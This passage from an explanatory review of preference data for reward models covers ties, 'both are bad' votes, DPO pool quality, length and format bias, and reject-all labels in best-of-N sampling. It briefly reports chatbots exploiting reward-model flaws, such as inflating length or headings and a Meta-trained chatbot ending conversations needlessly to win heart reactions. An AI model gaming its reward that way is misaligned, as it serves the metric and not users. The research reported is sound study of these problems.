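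A labelling team could do the same by giving raters a few saved pairs of responses every month. Suppose raters reject 15% of these pairs in January and 23% in June. If they also reject 30% of new pairs in June, they would have rejected about 22% by January's standard. But a developer who wants to satisfy current users may prefer the uncorrected figure, since people's needs may really have changed. Chen and colleagues suggest reporting both figures. They also suggest asking for a forced choice and a separate acceptability judgement, much like the dual-response surveys used in market research.

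### What a draw means

Rating systems usually treat a draw as evidence that two models are equally good, and move their ratings closer together. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on three Arena datasets covering text chats, web search and images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes were draws.

They ran four rating systems through the votes in order and had each system predict every result before updating its ratings. When the systems didn't update ratings after draws, accuracy improved by a relative 0.5–3%, even though they still had to predict draws. With Bradley–Terry ratings, for example, accuracy on the search data rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Leaving out the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the improvement came from skipping draws in the updates.

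Draws depended more on the prompt than on how close the models' ratings were. GPT-4.1 graded 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely for very easy prompts and 1.35 times as likely for highly objective ones. They were about equally common whether the models' ratings were close or far apart, though slightly rarer in the 10% of battles with the largest gaps.

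Tang and colleagues didn't separate ties from "both are bad" votes, so their draws probably include prompts that both models answered well and prompts that both answered badly. In Chen and colleagues' data, visitors rejected both answers on 14.7% of easy English prompts, compared with 17.2% of all English prompts. The extra draws on very easy prompts are therefore probably real ties between good answers. On hard prompts, a fall in ties could hide a rise in rejections of both answers.

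### What merging or dropping votes loses

Researchers handle ties and "both are bad" votes in several ways. In *Human level representation?*, forum user ehalit quotes early rating code that gives each model half a win for either kind of vote. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* counts a tie as half a win but "both are bad" as a loss. Other researchers drop both kinds.

The choice affects the scores. In the invented example below, 100 visitors compare models A and B in each of two periods. Those who pick a winner prefer A by two to one in both periods, but more visitors reject both answers in the later one.

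| Period | A wins | B wins | Tie | Both bad | A's lead if draws are dropped | A's lead if draws are half wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 42 | 21 | 19 | 18 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Later | 36 | 18 | 19 | 27 | 0.69 | 0.36 |

Counting rejections as half wins shrinks A's lead, even though visitors prefer A as strongly as before. Dropping the rejections keeps the lead stable but hides that visitors now accept fewer answers.

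*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) proposes a way to keep all four voting outcomes. It adds an imaginary "bad" model with a score of zero, and makes "both are bad" more likely when both real models have low scores. A score therefore describes a model's absolute quality as well as its position relative to others. But Chen and colleagues' results imply that this zero point would also shift as visitors became pickier, lowering the score of an unchanged model.

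In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) fitted 30 statistical models to 1.37 million Arena comparisons. Standard models that use a single number for people's tendency to call a tie had errors above 10% when predicting ties. Letting this tendency vary between pairs of chatbots reduced the errors about a hundredfold. The top chatbots kept similar ranks across the statistical models, so the treatment of ties matters more for predicting preference rates than for finding the best chatbot.

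Some sites offer no way to reject both answers. In *Add "both bad" option*, a user called ChuckMcSneed asked for that choice on Judge Arena, where people compare AI judges. A member of Atla, the company behind the site, replied that A, B and tie already cover every case, and that adding "both bad" would lead to "both good" and "both mediocre" as well. Those three options do cover every relative verdict, but they don't record whether the answers were good enough to use.

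### Patterns that one score per model can't fit

If one score per model explained the votes, the log odds of each model beating the next would add up to zero around any loop of models. Xing tested this on data from 57,477 Arena battles. Xing dropped ties and kept connected pairs with at least 100 remaining votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models.

Xing calculated the log odds for each pair and found the scores whose differences best matched them. The remainder, which no set of scores can match, is called the cyclic part. It made up 4.2% of the total squared log odds, with more weight given to pairs with more votes. Random noise produces some cyclic part even when the Bradley–Terry model is correct, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from that model. The cyclic part averaged 2.5% in these simulations and reached 4.2% in fewer than 1% of them.

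Scores therefore account for about 96% of the pattern, and noise alone would produce, on average, more than half of the remainder. The cyclic part appears whenever the size of the preference for A over C doesn't equal the sum of the preferences for A over B and B over C. This can happen even when there are no majorities that prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

The evidence is somewhat fragile, because the p-value rises from 0.008 to 0.06 if ties count as half wins. The votes also come from many people and prompts, and combining them can create a cyclic part even if each person's choices on each prompt fit a set of scores. The test therefore doesn't show that inattention caused the misfit, or that a reward model, which scores responses to a particular prompt, would have the same problem.

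Scores can mispredict comparisons between similar models. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) give the example of Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B. The 70B model won 64.7% of the battles between them that had a winner, but the two models' results against shared opponents imply only 60.3%, so no pair of scores can match both figures.

Across 1.8 million votes, the log odds of one version of a model beating another were 1.37 times as large as their scores predicted. A version predicted to win 70% of the time would therefore win about 76%. A plausible reason is that similar answers differ in only a few details, so differences in taste matter less and the better answer wins more consistently.

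Visitors also voted "tie" more often between versions of one model (44%) than between unrelated models (35%). This may explain why the results seem to conflict with Xing's attention model, which predicts weak preferences when differences are hard to see. Visitors who notice no difference can vote "tie", and dropping ties leaves the votes of people who did notice one. Counting ties as half wins lowers the multiplier from 1.37 to 1.19.

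Votes on two answers can't show how adding a third would affect the choice between them, so Bakshi and colleagues tested this with four AI judges. The third answer came from either a near-copy of one of the first two models or an unrelated model of similar strength. The near-copy took votes mostly from the model it resembled and shifted the log odds against that model by 0.10. In the pet-guessing example, where "feline" takes votes only from "cat", the shift would be 0.69.

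When Bakshi and colleagues compared choices within the same prompt, the shift was only 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. They also examined human choices in PRISM, where people rated two to four answers on one screen, and found a clear effect only for two versions of Claude. Vote-splitting between ordinary answers from similar models therefore seems much weaker than in Xu and colleagues' test with the Oppenheimer question.

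Some disagreements can't be detected from pairwise votes. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) describes two groups of people who would cast the same pairwise votes on six models. In the divided group, 60% rank the models a, b, c, d, e, f and 40% rank them in the reverse order. In the mixed group, people hold ten different rankings, but everyone's favourite is a, b or c. A Bradley–Terry model ranks a, b and c at the top for both groups. Those three include the favourite of everyone in the mixed group, but they are the models that 40% of the divided group like least.

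## Training experiments on the quality of the candidate pool

A candidate pool can be weak because even its best responses are poor, or because the responses in each pair are too alike for a model to learn much from the label. Three studies from 2025 varied the quality of the winning response and the gap between winner and loser. All three trained chatbots with DPO rather than training reward models, and used AI models to score each response separately. The results therefore show how the pool affects training, not how it affects a rater's pick.

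### Better winners or wider gaps

*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected responses from 17 open models and had a Llama model score each from 0 to 9. It then used sets of 30,000 response pairs to train Tülu 3 8B, an open chatbot that had not yet had preference training. One experiment varied the winner's score while keeping the same mix of score gaps between winner and loser. Models trained on pairs whose winner scored at least 8 averaged 9.35 points higher across six benchmarks than models trained on pairs whose winner scored 6 or less.

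That figure compares two extremes. When the team improved an ordinary dataset of 14,000 pairs step by step, requiring high scores added only 1.4 points. Selecting by score probably also favors easy prompts, which get more high-scoring responses, so the change in prompts may account for some of the gain.

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) started from the same chatbot and built six datasets, using a reward model to score the answers. The table sorts the datasets by the average score of their winning answers. The win rate comes from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares the chatbot's answers with a reference model's, and is corrected for answer length. Before training on these datasets, the chatbot had a win rate of 12.7%.

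| Winners' average score | Average gap | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6% |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2% |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3% |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3% |

Better winners raised the win rate regardless of the gap. With the gap held roughly constant, they added 7.1 to 8.7 points, while widening the gap with identical winners added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Better winners helped less on other tests. In the wide-gap datasets, for example, they added 3 points on a test of general knowledge and 0.7 on school mathematics.

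Pan and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. If winners and losers are statistically independent, DPO moves the chatbot towards

new probability ∝ starting probability × (frequency among winners / frequency among losers)^(1/β)

where β controls how far training can move the chatbot. Swapping one bad loser for another hardly changes this ratio for good responses. But if the pool contains no good responses, training has no direct way to make them more likely. Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the winners limits how good the chatbot can become.

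### Why the worst response makes a poor loser

Developers often generate several responses with the chatbot they are training, score them with a reward model, and pair the best with the worst. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested this with 200 responses per prompt. They picked responses at seven points from the lowest score to the highest, then trained four models separately on each of the 21 possible pairings, producing 84 chatbots.

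For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing the best response with the worst gave an AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 43.1%. Replacing the worst response with a response two standard deviations below the mean (roughly the fifth-worst of 200) raised the win rate to 48.1%. The next table comes from a follow-up experiment with 400 responses per prompt that always used the best response as the winner.

| Loser's score | Win rate |
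|---|---|
| Lowest of all | 42.0% |
| 2 standard deviations below the mean | 49.1% |
| 1 standard deviation below | 48.3% |
| At the mean | 48.2% |
| 1 standard deviation above | 42.3% |
| 2 standard deviations above | 28.4% |

Rejected responses scoring anywhere from the mean to two standard deviations below it worked about equally well. Very good rejected responses worked worst because they left the model little difference to learn from.

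The lowest-scoring response becomes more extreme as the sample grows. If scores follow a normal curve, the gap between best and worst averages 2.3 standard deviations with five responses and 5.5 with 200. Xiao, Ye and colleagues argue that training then overfits to outliers. Best-against-worst pairs gave the lowest training loss of the six datasets they tracked but did not produce the best chatbots. The win rate of chatbots trained on such pairs was 45.2% with five responses per prompt and 42.0% with 400. They propose taking the winner from the full sample and the loser from five responses chosen at random.

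He, Zhang and colleagues also found that wide gaps did harm. On average, gaps of 2 or 3 points beat gaps of 1 point by 1.29 and gaps of 4 or more points by 5.42. Prompts made better training data when different models' responses had similar scores than when the scores were widely spread, so a narrow range of scores in the pool isn't necessarily a handicap.

Pan and colleagues found no such harm, but they chose losers from a handful of responses per prompt, few of which can have been extreme outliers. The three studies also measure gaps on different scales. Pan and colleagues' wide gaps probably fall in the range where Xiao, Ye and colleagues found that the loser's score hardly matters. But the boundary of that range may vary. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025), which used only six responses per prompt, DPO did better in several cases when trained on two random responses than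 on the best and the worst.

### Weak pools that still work

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, trained Tülu 3 8B to prefer responses from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model over those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Before this training, Tülu 3 8B averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks, about the same as the larger Qwen model's 57.5. Afterward it averaged 63.4, compared with 63.0 when trained on its developers' own dataset, which used much stronger models to write and judge responses.

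Winners from the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged only 45.8, yet training on them raised the chatbot to 59.3 when the losers came from an even smaller model. A chatbot can therefore end up much better than the winners it learns from. The difference between two weak responses can show what makes a response better, and a stronger model can improve in that way beyond the level of either response.

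When Geng and colleagues tested all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, results improved as the score gap between winning and losing responses grew to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Better winning responses also helped, but the gains were small once those responses matched the chatbot's own level. This would reconcile the studies if the low-scoring winners used by He, Zhang and colleagues and by Pan and colleagues were worse than the chatbot's own responses.

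Training on a strong pool can also leave the chatbot worse than before, as happened when responses from the largest Qwen model were paired with responses from the next two sizes down. Geng and colleagues suspect that making the rejected response less likely suppressed good behaviour, because both responses were far better than the chatbot's own.

### What carries over to reward models

A chatbot trained with DPO partly learns to imitate the preferred responses. Pan and colleagues showed this by keeping the preferred responses fixed and generating new rejected ones during training. The chatbot's win rate was 37.6%, close to the 35.8% from simply training it to copy the preferred responses. A reward model doesn't write responses, so it can still learn from two bad responses which one is less bad. Low-quality preferred responses should therefore harm a reward model less than a chatbot trained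 with DPO.

The scores are another reason for caution, because "quality" in the DPO studies means whatever their scoring models rate highly. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) compared the labels in five public DPO datasets with a reward model's rankings. In four of the datasets, the two agreed on only 70–80% of pairs. The disagreements probably include errors in both the labels and the reward model's rankings.

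An older experiment, in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), compared reward models trained on pairs of very dissimilar responses with reward models trained on a random sample of pairs of the same size. For models with at least a billion parameters, the choice of training set made little difference. However, the experiment measured how much the responses differed in text, not in quality.

The main risk of training a reward model on a weak pool is that it will later have to score much better responses. Weak responses often differ in obvious ways, such as a wrong fact or an ignored instruction. If strong responses rarely contain such mistakes, their ranking depends on finer qualities, and the training labels contain little information about those. In a weak pool, raters mostly compare weak responses with each other, so these pairs also get the most weight in the Bradley–Terry fit.

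A direct test would train a reward model on weak models' responses and measure its accuracy on strong models' responses. The closest evidence comes from RLHF, where the chatbot's responses change while the reward model stays the same. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a reward model trained on the original chatbot's responses becomes unreliable as the chatbot changes. Retraining the reward model at intervals, with more weight on old responses that the current chatbot would be likely to write, improved results on summarization and chat.

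*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) addresses the same problem by repeatedly adapting the reward model to the chatbot's latest responses. On a task where the chatbot had to decide which requests to refuse, training went faster and the chatbot did better on new prompts. Neither experiment isolates the effect of quality, because a chatbot's later responses also differ in style and may exploit the reward model's mistakes.

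Accuracy on pairs like those in the training data doesn't rule out this problem. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), an AI judge with 79.2% accuracy on such pairs provided better rewards than a later, more accurate version of the same judge.

Researchers also use "weak-to-strong" for a different problem, where a weaker model provides the labels rather than the responses, as in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026).

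### How length and format become part of the reward

Suppose a pool contains responses from a strong model that writes long answers and a weak one that writes short answers. Raters care only about accuracy and always pick the more accurate response, which is also the longer one in 80% of pairs. Training a reward model on these choices raises the scores of responses that share features with the winners, including length.

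A reward model that could detect only length would score the longer response higher by ln(80/20), or 1.39. If the longer response were more accurate in just half the pairs, the difference would be zero. A real reward model can detect accuracy to some extent, and if it detected accuracy perfectly, length would not improve its predictions. But length is much easier to detect than a factual error, so the model learns to base its scores partly on length. Only the 20% of pairs in which a short, accurate response beats a long, inaccurate one are evidence against rewarding length.

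The error appears when length and accuracy are no longer correlated. If a chatbot generates 16 equally accurate responses, best-of-N sampling will tend to return the longest. A chatbot trained on the scores will learn to write longer responses, because that is easier than being accurate more often.

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reports that the longer response wins 56–63% of comparisons in open preference datasets, and that reward models turn this mild imbalance into a strong link between length and score. Some of the imbalance may arise because raters like length itself, a preference that can't be distinguished from judgments of quality in the labels.

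Geng and colleagues found that a model can greatly exaggerate a small difference between the responses it is trained on. They used DPO to train a chatbot to prefer responses with three bold section headings over responses with two, which indicated that more headings were better but not how many were enough. The chatbot's headings per response rose from 5.9 to 81.1, so that almost every word was a heading. When both responses in each training pair had three headings, the number hardly changed.

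*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that biased pairs making up less than 1% of the training data could give a reward model a significant format bias, which best-of-n sampling and DPO then exploited. So few are probably enough because hardly any of the other pairs contradict them.

Which model wrote a response can also work like a surface feature. He, Zhang and colleagues compared three datasets with equal shares of the chatbot's own responses and other models' responses. The trained chatbot averaged 29.4 on three benchmarks when either kind could win, and 23.4 when its own responses always won. When its own responses always lost, it averaged 15.9, lower than the 16.9 it averaged before training. The researchers suggest that the chatbot learned to recognise the source of a response instead of its quality. The drop below 16.9 could also have happened because DPO was lowering the probability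 of everything the chatbot normally writes.

In the datasets that Geng and colleagues built, the source also determined the winner in every pair, yet training worked well. Their winners and losers came from models in the same family, which probably write in similar styles. A developer can therefore reduce the risk by pairing models with similar styles, or by having each model supply both winners and losers.

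### Removing a surface feature

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) adds specially written pairs that contradict a false link in order to weaken it. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a second network to predict a feature, such as which response is longer, from the reward model's internal representation of the pair. The reward model is then penalised for making that feature easy to predict. Both methods require the developer to know which feature to target.

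Wang, Donoway and Murfet kept the existing pairs but changed how much each counted. They began with a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B and 74,508 preference pairs. They measured the reward model's bias with RM-Bench, which provides right and wrong responses to the same prompt in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. In Easy comparisons the right response has the more elaborate style, in Normal ones the styles match, and in Hard ones the wrong response has the more elaborate style.

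They then made many small changes to the trained network and checked which training pairs' losses rose and fell together with its losses on the three kinds of comparison. From this, they estimated how giving a pair more weight would change the model's results on each kind. They calculated weights that should make the model worse on Easy comparisons and better on Hard ones, and used them to train a new reward model. About 5% of the pairs got negative weights, so the researchers swapped the winner and loser in those pairs.

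| Test | Accuracy with original weights | Accuracy with new weights |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| RM-Bench Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| RM-Bench average | 66.9% | 66.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% |

The original model did worse than guessing on Hard comparisons, and the new weights brought it above 50%. Accuracy on Normal comparisons didn't improve, so the new model relied less on style but didn't get better at judging content. The researchers used RM-Bench both to calculate the weights and to test the result, so the gain on Hard comparisons may be less general than it looks. That gain came mainly from chat, where accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9%, while accuracy on code stayed at about 29%.

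With the new weights, accuracy on Easy comparisons fell from 96.3% to 52.2% for sensitive-sounding prompts that a chatbot should answer. The right response to these prompts is a full answer and the wrong one is often a short refusal, so length is a useful clue. Wang, Donoway and Murfet traced most of the drop to a small group of training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal. They then set separate targets for each subject area, which raised the RM-Bench average to 68.6% but lowered RewardBench 2 accuracy to 73.1%.

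## Training experiments with an option to reject every response

When the candidate pool is weak, neither response in many pairs is good enough to use. Raters who have to pick a winner can't record that, so a reward model can't learn it from their picks. An option to reject every response lets them record it, but the main experiment that trained a reward model on such labels used simulated raters.

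### What a forced pick hides

Suppose a poor pair of responses has scores of −1 and −2, and a good pair has scores of 3 and 2. Both pairs have a gap of 1 point, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that raters prefer the better response 73% of the time in each. The table shows what the multinomial logit model predicts if raters can also reject both responses and that option has a score of zero.

| Scores | Pick the better response | Pick the worse response | Reject both |
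|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and −2 | 24.5% | 9.0% | 66.5% |
| 3 and 2 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 3.5% |

Among raters who pick a response, 73% still pick the better one. The rejections add information about quality that the picks don't contain.

Developers need this information when a system has to decide whether to show a response at all. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models that decision as a choice between accepting a response and generating another. The right choice depends on the probability that the response is acceptable, which can't be determined from the gap between two scores.

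### How rejections fix the zero point

Rho and Lee treat rejecting everything as one more option in the choice set. Its value to the rater is the acceptability threshold, which can vary with the prompt. A factual question may have a higher threshold than a request for a story, for example. A response's score is its own value minus the threshold, so rejection always scores zero and the formula becomes

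P(i) = exp(r(i)) / (1 + sum of exp(r(j)) over every response j shown)

The 1 is exp(0), for the reject-all option. Dividing P(i) by the probability of rejection and taking the logarithm gives

r(i) = ln(P(i) / P(reject all))

If 50% of raters pick A, 20% pick B and 30% reject both, A scores ln(50/30), or 0.51, and B scores ln(20/30), or −0.41. If 100 were added to both scores, they would no longer fit the labels, because the model would predict almost no rejections.

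A positive score means that most raters would accept the response if it were the only one available. But scores can't be used to rank responses to different prompts by quality. A poem that scores 2 and code that scores 1 are both acceptable, but the poem isn't necessarily better, because the prompts have different thresholds.

Developers often even out lopsided training data, and Rho and Lee warn against doing so here. If Q is an option's real share of the choices and H is its share after rebalancing, the learned score is

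true score + ln(H(i)/Q(i)) − ln(H(reject)/Q(reject))

Suppose raters reject both responses on 60 of 100 screens, pick the first on 20 and pick the second on 20. Deleting 40 of the rejections leaves 20 of each outcome but raises every score by ln 3, or about 1.1, so a response with a true score of −1 rises above zero and seems acceptable. The order of the scores doesn't change, and a developer who knows that a random third of the rejections remain can correct the scores by subtracting ln 3. Deleting all the rejections makes the zero point arbitrary again.

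Rho and Lee prefer to use the rejection rate as a diagnostic. A very high rate means the chatbot needs more training. A very low rate means ordinary pairwise labels may be enough.

### False acceptances in best-of-N sampling

In best-of-N sampling, a false acceptance occurs when the selected response is unacceptable but the reward model scores it above zero. Rho and Lee show that false acceptances become more likely as N grows on hard prompts, where the chatbot rarely writes an acceptable response. Each extra response to such a prompt is probably unacceptable, and the reward model may mistakenly score it above zero.

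For example, suppose a chatbot never writes an acceptable response to some prompt, and the reward model independently gives 5% of its responses a positive score by mistake. The chance of accepting a bad response is 5% with one response, 56% with 16 and 81% with 32. On easier prompts, the additional responses include good ones, and the reward model usually picks one of those.

To fix this, they raise the score threshold as N grows. They score many responses to hard prompts with the reward model and find the share at or below zero. They then set the threshold for N responses so that the best of N fails it as often as a single response fails a threshold of zero. If 95% of single responses score at or below zero, the threshold for 16 responses is the score that only 0.3% of single responses exceed.

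Rho and Lee tested this on film reviews. They trained a 270-million-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 to write positive reviews, then gave it the openings of 12,000 negative reviews and had it complete each one twice. A sentiment classifier scored the completions from −1 to 1, and those with positive scores counted as acceptable. Rejecting both completions had a score of zero. To simulate a rater's choice, they added random noise to all three scores and recorded the option with the highest result. They trained the reward model on 10,000 of these choices.

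With ordinary best-of-N sampling, false acceptances rose from 104 to 210 as the number of responses increased from one to 32, even though the average quality of the selected responses improved. The alternative method generated 16 responses and stopped if the best scored above 0.599. Otherwise, it generated another 16 and required a score above 0.748.

| Result | Best of 32, threshold of zero | Two rounds of 16, raised thresholds |
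|---|---|---|
| Bad response accepted | 210 | 63 |
| Bad response rejected | 177 | 336 |
| Good response accepted | 1,539 | 1,053 |
| Good response rejected | 74 | 548 |

(The paper describes 1,000 test prompts, but these counts add up to 2,000.)

Rho and Lee report the fall from 210 to 63 false acceptances as a 70% cut in reliability failures. The system also rejected 474 more good responses, about three for every false acceptance it avoided. That may be a good trade for a customer-service chatbot that can pass the conversation to a person, but not for one that writes stories. When they kept the threshold at zero in both rounds to save time, the average run took 6.2 seconds instead of 8.0, but there were 225 false acceptances.

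The experiment shows that a reward model can learn a roughly correct zero point when labels follow the model's assumptions exactly. The simulated raters' noise came from the distribution that the multinomial logit model assumes. The noise was also large compared with the scores, so these raters would reject both reviews 16% of the time when both were perfectly positive, and only 58% of the time when both were perfectly negative. Real raters may be more consistent, but they may also reject responses for reasons the model leaves out.

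The 70% figure is better evidence for strict thresholds than for reject-all labels, because raising the threshold reduces false acceptances with any reward model whose scores partly separate good responses from bad ones. A fairer test would compare this reward model with an ordinary Bradley–Terry model whose threshold was set using a small batch of accept-or-reject labels.

### What happens to real rejections

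NVIDIA's raters for HelpSteer2-Preference (Wang and colleagues) could already reject both responses, but the developers used those labels only to clean the data. Under the guidelines, raters were to choose "Neither response is valid" if neither response followed the instructions or gave a correct answer, and "only for egregious issues". If both responses had room for improvement but no critical error, raters had to pick one.

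A zero point learned from these labels would therefore separate useless responses from barely usable ones, well below the quality most developers would want to show a user. The wording of the button affects where that zero point falls, so it matters as much as including the button.

Wang and colleagues removed the individual rejections from HelpSteer2-Preference. Raters rejecting both responses or skipping the task left fewer than 10% of tasks with under three usable ratings. The rejection rate could be higher or lower, because this figure includes skips but excludes tasks that still had three usable ratings after a rejection was removed.

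HelpSteer3-Preference has a stricter rule, under which one rater's rejection removes the pair. If each rater independently has a 5% chance of rejecting a pair, the rule would remove 14% of pairs with three raters and 23% with five. It probably removes many of the worst pairs, which a reward model would need to learn the threshold for an acceptable response.

*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* does learn from real rejections, using up to 1.5 million votes from Chatbot Arena. If two chatbots have scores a and b, it gives the probability of a "both are bad" vote as

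1 / (1 + exp(a) + exp(b))

This is the same as Rho and Lee's formula for rejecting two responses. The model also has a parameter for ties, and if that parameter is set so that ties never happen, the two models are identical.

However, it predicts how well each of 130 chatbots will do on a prompt before any of them has answered, so it can't screen individual responses. In a live test, a system that sent each prompt to the chatbot with the highest predicted score earned an Arena rating of 1389, compared with 1364 for the best single chatbot it could use. That result depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't test the zero point.

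The zero point can also show whether two evenly matched chatbots are both reliable, which pairwise scores can't. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* reports that OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini and its reasoning model o1 are about equally likely to meet visitors' minimum standard for a suspenseful horror story, but not equally likely to meet it for arithmetic.

### Judging one response at a time

Developers can also collect accept-or-reject labels on single responses. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether users of Meta's chatbot would react to a message with a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of heart reactions. Training a chatbot partly on these scores raised that rate by 28% in a live test.

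A heart means much more than that a message was acceptable, and the lack of one doesn't mean the user rejected it. Only about 0.1% of messages got a heart. The reward model sometimes penalised appropriate refusals because users rarely gave hearts to refusals. The chatbot also learned to end conversations unnecessarily, since users often gave hearts to friendly farewells. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%.

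Han and colleagues also rebalanced their data so that 10% of the training examples had a heart. By Rho and Lee's formula, this multiplies the predicted odds of a heart by 111, so a predicted chance of 50% corresponds to a real chance of about 0.9%. This doesn't matter if developers only compare scores, but they would have to correct for it before using a score as a probability.

*RLBFF* (2025) turns written feedback into yes-or-no labels for whether a response satisfies a particular principle, and trains reward models on those labels. This question may be easier to answer consistently than the broader question of whether a response is acceptable. But a response can satisfy one principle and still be unacceptable, so a developer would have to decide which principles are essential.

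Another approach includes a refusal among the candidate responses. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, had four models answer 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Half the document sets they supplied lacked the passage needed to answer. In those cases, a response that declined to answer was preferred to any that attempted one. Training on these and similar pairs improved accuracy on their legal benchmark by up to 25.6 percentage points.

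A reward model trained this way can compare an answer directly with a refusal, without a separate zero point. But refusals are usually short, and the results depended heavily on balancing the lengths of the responses. An AI judge supplied the labels, and Franzone and colleagues discarded ties, so they dropped pairs in which both models invented an answer to an unanswerable question. HelpSteer3-Preference similarly leaves out rejected pairs.

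### Ratings beside comparisons

Raters can rate responses on an absolute scale in the same task in which they compare them. Wang and colleagues compared reward models trained on HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings with models trained on its pairwise preferences, using the same prompts and responses. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score, the model trained on ratings scored 93.0% and the best model trained only on preferences scored 92.7%. A model trained on ratings and then on preferences scored 93.7%.

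The two kinds of label therefore work well together for ranking, but RewardBench doesn't test whether the scores identify acceptable responses. The second stage of training may weaken the absolute scale, because the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't fix the zero point.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tests the absolute scale more directly. Its reward model gives a probability for each rating from 1 to 9, and training makes the winner of each pair likely to get a higher rating than the loser. A second version also learns from labels that mark each response as good (ratings 7–9), normal (4–6) or bad (1–3).

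Experts picked 100 clearly good responses and 100 clearly bad ones. The version trained only on pairs already scored most of the good ones above 5 and most of the bad ones below it. Since pairs contain no absolute standard, this probably came from what the underlying language model associated with high and low ratings. Adding the quality labels moved the scores towards the ends of the scale and cut the calibration error from 10.6% to 5.2%.

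The harder test used 500 role-playing questions with 5 to 10 responses each. A Bradley–Terry model gave its highest score to a bad response on 46% of questions, and the quality-label version did so on 41%, compared with 69% for a random choice. Some questions may have had only bad responses, but the quality-label version's better scale didn't remove most of the failures.

The quality labels also lowered RewardBench accuracy by 0.2 to 2.4 points for all four model sizes, but improved accuracy on a benchmark of verifiable answers. The researchers suspect the drop came from errors in the labels for general prompts, which AI produced and people lightly corrected.

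### Why a tie button isn't enough

Tie models make better use of comparisons, but they don't determine where zero falls on the score scale, so it still has to be set arbitrarily. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes two such models. In one of them, Davidson's, the probability of a tie depends only on the gap between the two scores and a parameter for how readily people call ties. With that parameter set to 1, the model predicts a 31% chance of a tie both for a pair scoring −1 and −2 and for a pair scoring 3 and 2.

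Experiments have given mixed results on whether ties help training. *Reward Lightning* (2026), which trains a reward model for generated video, reports that an ordinary Bradley–Terry model often gives tied videos clearly different scores, while a tie model gives them similar scores. *TODO* (2024) found that DPO with ties consistently beat ordinary DPO. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) also found benefits, and suggested that human-labelled data with ties could improve the method further.

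By contrast, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) trained reward models on scientists' ratings of AI-generated hypotheses and found that accuracy was higher when tied pairs were left out. But the test also excluded ties, so models got no credit for recognising that two hypotheses were equally good.

### When a rejection doesn't mean a bad response

Raters may reject a pair to avoid the work of comparing it, just as they may press a tie button.

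Suppose 10% of raters reject every pair without reading it. The fitted scores of the good pair fall from 3 and 2 to 1.57 and 0.57, while those of the poor pair fall only from −1 and −2 to −1.15 and −2.15. The gap within each pair stays at 1 point, so careless rejections distort the absolute scale, especially for good responses, but do not change the ranking. If raters are more likely to reject long responses without reading them, the reward model could also learn to penalise length. Developers can look for careless raters by including a few pairs in which one response is plainly acceptable.

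Thresholds also differ between raters. Two companies supplied raters for HelpSteer3-Preference, and if one company's raters were stricter, the zero point would be higher for all the tasks they rated. Thresholds can change over time too. Chatbot Arena's visitors judged 14 pairs of models often in both 2023 and 2024, and the rise in "both are bad" votes on those pairs corresponds to a rise of about 0.5 in the zero point. A response that scored 0.4 at the start would score −0.1 at the end.

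Assuming IIA causes a more basic problem, because the model then predicts fewer rejections whenever another response is added to the set. Suppose a response with a true score of 1 appears with three near-duplicates. A rater who dislikes one will dislike them all, so 27% of raters reject all four, the same share that would reject one shown alone. The remaining 73% split evenly, leaving each response with 18% of the picks and a fitted score of ln(18/27), or −0.4. The reward model would be trained to score the response as unacceptable, although almost three-quarters of raters would accept it. This matters because responses sampled from a single chatbot are often similar.

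Rejections caused by indecision, as in Dhar's experiments, would have an even larger effect. By this formula, the laptop in his experiments would score 0.75 when offered alone and −0.57 when offered beside an equally attractive one, if the students who chose a laptop split evenly between the two.

Showing raters one response at a time and asking whether it is acceptable avoids both problems, because no other responses can split the picks or cause indecision. But raters would then be more likely to miss omissions that a comparison would reveal.
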